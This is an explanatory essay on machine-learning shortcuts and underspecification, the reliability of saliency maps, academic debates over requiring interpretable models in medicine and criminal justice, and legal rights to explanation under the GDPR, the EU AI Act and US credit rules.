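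A lower score on new data doesn't always mean that a model has used a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed.

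### Guessing from shared words

Language models used shortcuts too. In one common test, a model receives two sentences and must predict whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models were answering yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This rule usually worked in the main training set, where they counted 2,158 examples for which it gave the right answer and 261 for which it gave the wrong one.

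They wrote 30,000 examples from templates and called the collection HANS, after the horse. The rule gives the right answer in half of them and fails in the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, it and three other models were nearly always right when the rule worked, but their accuracy was usually below 10% when it failed, although guessing would have scored 50%.

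The fault showed in the models' answers once the test contained the right questions, so nobody had to look inside the models to find it. When the researchers added similar examples to the training data, the models improved a lot. This suggests that the models had learned the shortcut from the data and that their design did not prevent them from learning better.

### Underspecification

Two models with the same test score may rely on different shortcuts. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The procedure does not determine which of these models the developer will get.

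They illustrated this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Suppose cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. It also fits β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both versions match the early data equally well. But a patient infects three others in the first version (0.3 × 10) and 1.4 in the second (0.7 × 2), so without any countermeasures the disease would eventually infect about 94% of the population in the first case and 51% in the second. A test on more early data could not separate them.

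D'Amour and his colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or pixelated pictures. Networks that screened photographs for diabetic eye disease equally well also performed differently from one another when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

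McCoy and other colleagues trained BERT 100 times. All the versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on HANS examples that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66%.

Breiman had used his Rashomon effect to warn against trusting a single model's account of nature. D'Amour's practical lesson is that a developer who chooses by test score alone is choosing at random among models that may fail in different ways. He and his colleagues recommend adding tests of the specific behaviour the application needs, but developers must first know what that behaviour is.

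### The sanity checks

Saliency maps can mislead too, so people cannot rely on them to help choose among equally accurate models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, which left the network unable to recognize anything.

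Maps from the plain gradient method changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharp and attractive pictures, barely changed and still traced the outline of the animal. Adebayo and his colleagues pointed out that a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using the network. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods again gave much the same maps as for networks trained on the correct labels.

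The outline of a bird in the map would look just as convincing if the network had used the sky or had learned nothing, yet a viewer who sees it is likely to conclude that the network recognized the bird. A map should at least depend on the network's weights, but one that passes this check can still give a poor account of how the network uses them.

In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues reported that common versions of relevance propagation, and many related methods, gave maps that hardly depended on a network's later layers. Several developers of relevance propagation replied in 2023 that the randomization test was unreliable, partly because a network with randomized upper layers still passes on much of the information from the lower ones. The finding about the copyright tag doesn't depend on who is right, because the edited pictures confirmed it without using a map.

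Adebayo and other colleagues later tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they do not already suspect. They built models known to rely on a planted cue. The explanation methods worked poorly when users did not know what to look for, especially with a cue that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also highlighted a cue that the model did not use. Explanation methods are therefore most useful for faults like the copyright tag, which anyone can recognize once a map highlights it.

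### Shortcuts in newer models

The networks in these studies are small and old by current standards. Larger and more varied training data should make many superficial cues less useful, and gwern expected general skills to replace them. Studies from 2025 suggest this has only partly happened.

Chantal Shaib and colleagues found that large language models, including GPT-4o, can associate a sentence pattern with a topic and answer based on that pattern. A model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but means nothing. These models relied too much on the order of the parts of speech, whereas the models McCoy tested had ignored word order and relied on shared words.

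Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice medical exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that reasons its way to the answer should still be able to reject the alternatives. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3, with four other models in between. The two models built to reason step by step lost the least. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because people may also find the new format harder, and the researchers did not measure how much.

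In another study that year, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the images from medical questions that were supposed to require them. Leading models, including GPT-5, still often chose the right answer. Some of these answers may have been sensible guesses from the patient's history, but even so, a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. These results do not show how often the stronger models released since then take such shortcuts.

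## 2016 to 2026: the arguments over requiring explanations

Explanation methods had revealed that a model was using the copyright tag to recognize horse pictures, but some of them also produced convincing outlines for networks with random weights. Researchers disagreed over whether people should have to understand a model before relying on it.

On 7 December 2017, four researchers publicly debated whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. They did so at NIPS in Long Beach, California, the same conference at which Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it is necessary, and Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger, of Cornell University, argued that it is not. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of that day's symposium, lists Caruana and Simard among the organizers. The official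 programme entry, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), leaves out Weinberger.

LeCun compared models to drugs. Drug companies test a new drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial early if too many patients die. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In his view, testing mattered most. Caruana answered with the pneumonia study, in which the test scores had not revealed the asthma rule. LeCun conceded only that people must test carefully.

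### Several things called interpretability

People who ask for an interpretable model may want quite different things. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes four.

| Meaning | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | A short list of rules |
| Decomposability | Every input and every weight has a meaning of its own | An additive model with named inputs |
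| Algorithmic transparency | People can prove how the training procedure will behave | Linear regression |
| Post-hoc interpretability | A separate account tells people something useful about an answer | A neural network with a saliency map |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear formula with thousands of inputs is too long for anyone to work through, and its weights mean little if the inputs are complicated combinations of measurements. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

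A single readable weight can also mislead. In a formula for flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination may look harmful if those inputs are left out.

Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when a test score leaves out something they care about. An employer may want a hiring program to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to write a formula for ethics. He asks researchers to state which kind of interpretability they mean and, if that kind is post-hoc, to show that it achieves its purpose.

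### Errors that tests miss

Caruana argued in the debate that someone who can read a model may notice a fault that its test score doesn't reveal. In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a different lesson from the same study. He pointed out that the records reflected treatment for every patient, not only those with asthma, so changing one weight does not enable the model to predict who would die untreated. London worried that a readable model could even encourage this mistake, because people easily take its associations for causes.

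London proposes treating models like drugs, which regulators approve for particular conditions. Developers would name the decisions for which they have tested a model and discourage its use for others.

This is good advice, and it would have ruled out using the pneumonia models to decide whom to send home. But someone has to notice the problem first, as people on the pneumonia project did by reading a rule.

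The test may also be flawed. In an interview with the magazine Gulan, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described a model that was supposedly almost perfect at predicting whether an embryo would implant. Its data, however, included many easy cases that needed no AI. She said interpretable models avoid this problem because other people can check them independently. Her claim seems too strong, because the flaw was in the choice of cases, and an outsider would need to see the test data to find it.

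Some errors are obvious from the output, but their cause is hard to find. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as good when other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that outsiders will never know what went wrong, because the model is secret.

### Contesting a decision

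Someone who is refused a loan may want to know why, either to make a stronger application next time or, as Lipton says, to challenge a false premise. In 2017 the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole despite an excellent record. The board had his high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial product that many American courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his form, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the company kept its formula secret.

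Such mistakes are probably common. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the same error rate to argue that more than half of all forms would contain a mistake. She adds that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out.

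The usual reply is that people can contest a decision without seeing the whole model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, it might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) consider counterfactual explanation one of the few post-hoc methods that clearly answer a question people ask, though the answer applies only to that applicant.

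Rudin objects that there are often several such changes. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant. She prefers models designed to give short reasons. For example, a lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four bad past trades. The list might have hundreds of conditions, but each rejected applicant would need to see only one that applied.

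Rodríguez only needed to know whether the mistake had changed his score. The company could have told him by running his form again with the answer corrected, while keeping the formula secret. An interpretable model would have helped more with a different complaint, that the formula was counting the wrong things.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable from the start. Much of her argument depends on the claim that such models are usually as accurate as others, or nearly so. She makes this claim mainly for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments.

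Her main example is a rival to COMPAS. CORELS is a program that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County in Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

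- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that they and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. Anyone can read the first rule and object that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20.

This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it isn't a machine learning model. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it was right only about 65% of the time on records from the same county. When nobody can predict an outcome well, a simple rule can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than interpretable ones.

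In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize from the company. The result agrees with what Bruce Hoadley had said about credit scorecards in his reply to Breiman.

In New York, Rudin helped predict failures in the electrical grid from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods' results differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, a benefit that a contest on fixed data would not measure.

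She also gives a more general reason to expect good interpretable models, based on Breiman's Rashomon effect. She conjectures that if the set of equally good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The conjecture doesn't provide a way to find that model. The search can be very hard, and many organizations have no staff trained to do it.

Even some of her allies think the choice is harder than this. Caruana says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, the abstract of a 2018 talk, that people must often trade accuracy for intelligibility. Breiman's letter-recognition test supports him, since a forest made about a quarter as many errors as a single tree. The data were in a table, but its columns were measurements of printed shapes, whose meanings are much less obvious than those of age or debt.

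Rudin's claim is most doubtful for pictures, where a list of rules about separate pixels would be useless. Her group built a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might identify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these models are roughly as accurate as the original networks, though they are harder to train. In a later statement to the US Senate, she said without such reservations that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes in computer vision.

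A network of this kind is still partly opaque because it also learns what counts as similar. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network could rate two patches as similar when people saw no resemblance. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine but defends partly interpretable networks like these, including one that reads mammograms.

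Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, which avoids most of the argument about accuracy. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how well interpretable methods did. The stricter rule would not reduce measured accuracy, so it is hard to argue that it would harm patients. Companies that sell secret models would bear the cost, and Rudin admits that applying the rule too broadly could discourage useful work by industry. She also accepts black boxes for lower-stakes uses, and in an interview with AIhub she gives the examples of advertising and output that a person can check afterwards.

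### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London argues more broadly that medicine has never met the standard that critics set for machines. Psychiatrists have given lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Experienced doctors also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in untested ways that they cannot fully explain.

He argues that plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they had a theory that this would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were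 getting more cancer and dying more often than the others.

London concludes that doctors should first ask whether a treatment or model works, and that a general preference for simpler, less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice". In an earlier article, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London warned that professionals tend to overrate their own judgement compared with statistical methods.

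Grote replies that results from drug trials carry over to new patients better than a model's test scores do. Hospitals may label data differently, treat different patients or use different cameras, and any of these can change a model's accuracy, whereas a new scanner does not change the effect of aspirin. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers at the edge of the film scored well at first but did worse at a new hospital.

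Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that a model's benefit to patients depends on how doctors and patients interpret its answers. Preferring an accurate black box may therefore itself be a "lethal prejudice", the phrase London used for the opposite preference.

London can answer part of this. He wants models judged by trials rather than by scores on a held-out test set. The trials would compare the model with ordinary care, measure what happens to patients, and include a plan to keep checking the model afterwards. They would also measure how doctors use the model. His comparison with aspirin therefore holds for a model that has passed such a trial, but not for one that has only scored well on old records.

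### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, asked people on Twitter to imagine a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a machine that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the machine to be illegal.

The question takes the 90% for granted, and the evidence about shortcuts gives a reason to doubt that it would last. Suppose a share q of the hospital's patients differ from those in the test, and the machine cures only 50% of them. Its overall cure rate is then

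(1 − q) × 90% + q × 50% = 90% − q × 40%

This is above 80% as long as q is below 10/40, or 25%. The machine can therefore fail half of the unfamiliar patients and still save more lives overall, if fewer than one patient in four is unfamiliar. If it failed more than half of them, the limit would be lower than 25%.

| Machine's cure rate for unfamiliar patients | Machine is better overall if their share is below |
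|---|---|
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | about 14% |
| 0% | about 11% |

The calculation favours the machine over a fairly wide range, but it assumes that the human surgeon still cures 80% of the unfamiliar patients. If those patients are difficult for everyone and the human surgeon cures only 60% of them, the limit rises from 25% to 50%. The calculation also treats the cure rates of 90% and 80% as exact. With only 100 patients each, two equally good surgeons would differ by ten points or more by chance about one time in twenty.

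The average also doesn't show which patients do worse. If q is 20%, the machine cures 82% of all patients, slightly more than the human surgeon. But each unfamiliar patient has a 50% chance of being cured by the machine, compared with 80% by the surgeon, and the unfamiliar patients may all come from a group that the test left out.

The best policy may be to use both surgeons. If the hospital could recognize the unfamiliar fifth of patients and send them to the human, the overall cure rate would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%, or 88%. Understanding the machine could add six percentage points to the cure rate, because the hospital might then know which patients to send to each surgeon. The hospital might eventually learn this from careful records of who recovered, but only after the machine had failed many patients.

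Rudin rejects this choice. She and the historian Joanna Radin described a similar question put to an audience at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. In that version, 15% of the human surgeon's patients would die, compared with 2% of the robot's. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin complained that nobody had said why the robot had to be a black box. Their objection is fair wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. Nobody has shown that one exists for surgery, and if none does, the patient still has to choose between the human surgeon and the black-box robot.

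### A double standard for machines

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand fuller explanations from machines than from one another. A judge or doctor who explains a decision describes beliefs and aims, not the activity of brain cells. Zerilli and his colleagues think a similar level of explanation should be enough for a machine, and that some proposals for transparency set an unrealistically high standard.

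People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. All four were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

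Lipton similarly observes that nobody can work through another person's thinking step by step, and that the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that explains it, so people are interpretable only post hoc. He adds that admissions officers have credited decisions to virtues such as leadership when the explanation disguised racial discrimination, and he warns against building machines that do the same.

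In a 2022 reply, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard for some situations, such as driverless cars. One good reason for it is that people know roughly how other people fail. Lipton suggests that someone might reasonably hand control to a model that made mistakes only where humans do. Image networks also make mistakes where humans would not, because a change too small for a person to see can make them misclassify a picture.

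Another reason is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer affects one branch of a bank, while a faulty model can repeat its mistake at every branch. But neither reason shows that the people whom machines would replace make better decisions. Where human decisions are poor and nobody can explain them either, requiring explanations only from machines may preserve the worse decisions.

### Other ways to reach the same ends

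Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. Krishnan therefore doubts that opacity is the real problem, and she treats interpretability as one possible solution rather than the goal. She thinks people should say what they want and consider every way of getting it.

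Evidence of discrimination supports this argument. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County. Among people who were not arrested again, the program had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The reporters did not need the formula to find this, which suggests that bias can be detected without an interpretable model, at least for differences in error rates. Rudin disagreed, telling Gulan that nobody can properly detect bias without one.

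In the same investigation, ProPublica also fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, the reporters wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She thinks the real formula probably used age in a more complicated way than theirs did, and race may have made up for the difference. If so, the reporters' formula predicted the scores fairly accurately but was wrong about how COMPAS produced them.

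Krishnan's approach of replacing interpretability with specific tests also requires people to know their aims in advance, so it works best for faults they already expect. A hospital can test whether a model works for women, or with a different scanner, only if someone thinks to. Nobody thought to test for a copyright tag until a relevance map highlighted it.

### False reassurance

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a different objection. They called it a "false hope" that current post-hoc methods could explain individual decisions, though they did not deny that doctors would benefit from understanding a model. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung, and a doctor who sees signs of disease there will probably assume that the model used them. But the same area also contains other features, such as the edge of the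 heart or a texture left by the X-ray machine, and the map does not show which features the model used.

They recommended thorough testing of models instead of explanations for individual patients. The legal scholar Boris Babic and his colleagues took a similar view of health care that year. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarizes their view.

Rudin agrees with much of this, though she prefers interpretable models to more testing. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky that look nearly the same, although one explains the label "husky" and the other the label "flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers may not realize how little it explains. In slides from 2021, Rudin wrote that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority".

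Bordt and colleagues trace the trouble to methods that do not answer a definite question. LIME and several rivals are all supposed to show which inputs were important, but they can give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations to statistics such as an average, which summarize something large in a few numbers. Even trained scientists often misread well-defined statistics, and a doctor is less likely to correctly read one whose meaning nobody has settled.

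*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a recent article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the black box's reasoning. It argues that approximations can give users a better working understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify decisions. A map of an underground railway distorts distances but still helps passengers. The comparison holds only if the approximation is accurate about what the user needs to know, which experiments can test.

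### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a simple formula with its weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at knowing when to follow it. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much to look at. These results count against interpretable models as well as post-hoc explanations.

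In other experiments, published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, such as judging whether a review was favourable. AI advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

In the most relevant medical experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of sudden breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia far too often in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as bone density for the model that relied on age. Without AI, the clinicians were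 right 73% of the time.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have alerted clinicians to the biased models, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a gain that could easily have been due to chance. They did not make matters worse, though the warning about false reassurance might suggest they would. About two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped them use the maps. Grote cites other studies in which faulty algorithmic advice misled clinicians.

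Explanations help people more when they make an answer easy to check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested an exit and sometimes made mistakes. In hard mazes, people who saw the suggested path highlighted were less likely to accept a wrong answer, because they could trace the path and see whether it crossed a wall. In easy mazes, where they could check the answer without help, the highlighting made little difference. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't provide this kind of check, because a doctor who looks at the highlighted area still has to make the diagnosis.

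Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so the average could hide cases where explanations helped, as they did with the mazes.

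The medical debate has since shifted towards who makes the final decision. In a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who receives only a suggestion can compare it with other evidence and reject it. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could do this too, but the biased models still lowered their accuracy by about eleven points.

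## 2016 to 2026: laws that ask for the reasons behind a decision

Lawmakers began to require explanations while researchers still disagreed about whether explanations help. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Under it, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company lets a computer make an important decision about them. Lawyers argued about what these words require until the EU's highest court ruled on them in 2025.

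### Whether the GDPR created a right to explanation

Article 22 of the regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where the article allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 gives people access to their data and to the "meaningful information". Only recital 71, in the introductory text, mentions an explanation of a decision already reached. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding.

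Two Oxford researchers, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), started the dispute when they wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the law would "effectively create" such a right for anyone affected by an algorithm's decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because it required a company to describe only how its system worked in general, which the company could do before making any decision. They stressed that lawmakers had mentioned an explanation in the recital but left it out of Article 22's binding list of safeguards.

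Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that the information had to be meaningful to the person receiving it, and so had to help that person use the right to contest. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of a decision. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the model can work out what it did with a particular applicant. That helps with a short scorecard, but much less with a neural network.

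Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more cautious, concluding in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that the texts were too muddled to firmly support a right to explanation and that countries might read them differently.

### The refused phone contract

A case about a €10-a-month phone contract in Austria settled much of this. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman, identified in court papers as CK, because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more.

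The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The score also suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal, so even a perfectly clear explanation of it would not have helped her understand why she was refused.

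The company added nothing after losing, but the city authorities in Vienna decided that it had done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address,
- the formula,
- the value she had received for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

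The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.

The phone operator had refused the contract, while Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the assessment. The Court had already ruled on this arrangement in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

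In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. They reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling comes close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The judges also used recital 71 to interpret the binding article.

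### Why the formula was not enough

The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. A company has this duty even if its model is complicated.

The judges held that sending someone an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet the requirement, because neither is short and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

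Invented figures show the difference. Suppose the company uses the formula

score = 0.5 × age points + 0.3 × address points + 0.2 × contract history points

and the operator requires a score of 50. CK has 60 points for age, 20 for address and 40 for contract history, so her score is 30 + 6 + 8, or 44. The formula alone does not tell her what earns address points. A counterfactual might tell her that her previous address, worth 45 points, would have raised the score to 51.5. She could then check that the company had the right address, or argue that her neighbourhood is a poor guide to whether she pays her bills.

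The company could also truthfully tell her that 12 more age points would have been enough. If it may choose which change to report, it can pick the one least embarrassing or hardest to dispute. The ruling does not settle how many such changes a company must disclose.

A company can no longer automatically withhold an explanation by citing a trade secret. The judges found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This lets a judge compare an explanation with the formula even if the applicant never sees the formula. Such a check would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, who could not find out how much the mistake on his COMPAS form had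 mattered.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment, education and law enforcement. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the industry group Leaseurope, notes that the list also includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure.

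A person has a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

This may require less detail about the model than the GDPR does. For example, a bank might explain that an employee considered the applicant's income and credit score of 44, and refused mainly because the score was low, without explaining the score itself. Patients will often have no claim under Article 86, because AI built into medical devices usually counts as high-risk under a different list, Annex I.

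The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on technical standards being ready, but the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

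It is unclear whether the delay extends to Article 86. The article is in a section on remedies, in a different chapter from the duties of companies that make and use high-risk systems, and it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so people may already have the right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. People may also not know to ask, since Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for the related duty to tell them that a high-risk system is involved.

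### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The duty is the same whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network makes the decision. America's Credit Unions explains to its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or an inadequate score.

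Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see its relevance. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must therefore explain its decision faithfully but does not have to justify it, so a lender whose model relied on a shortcut could comply by naming the shortcut.

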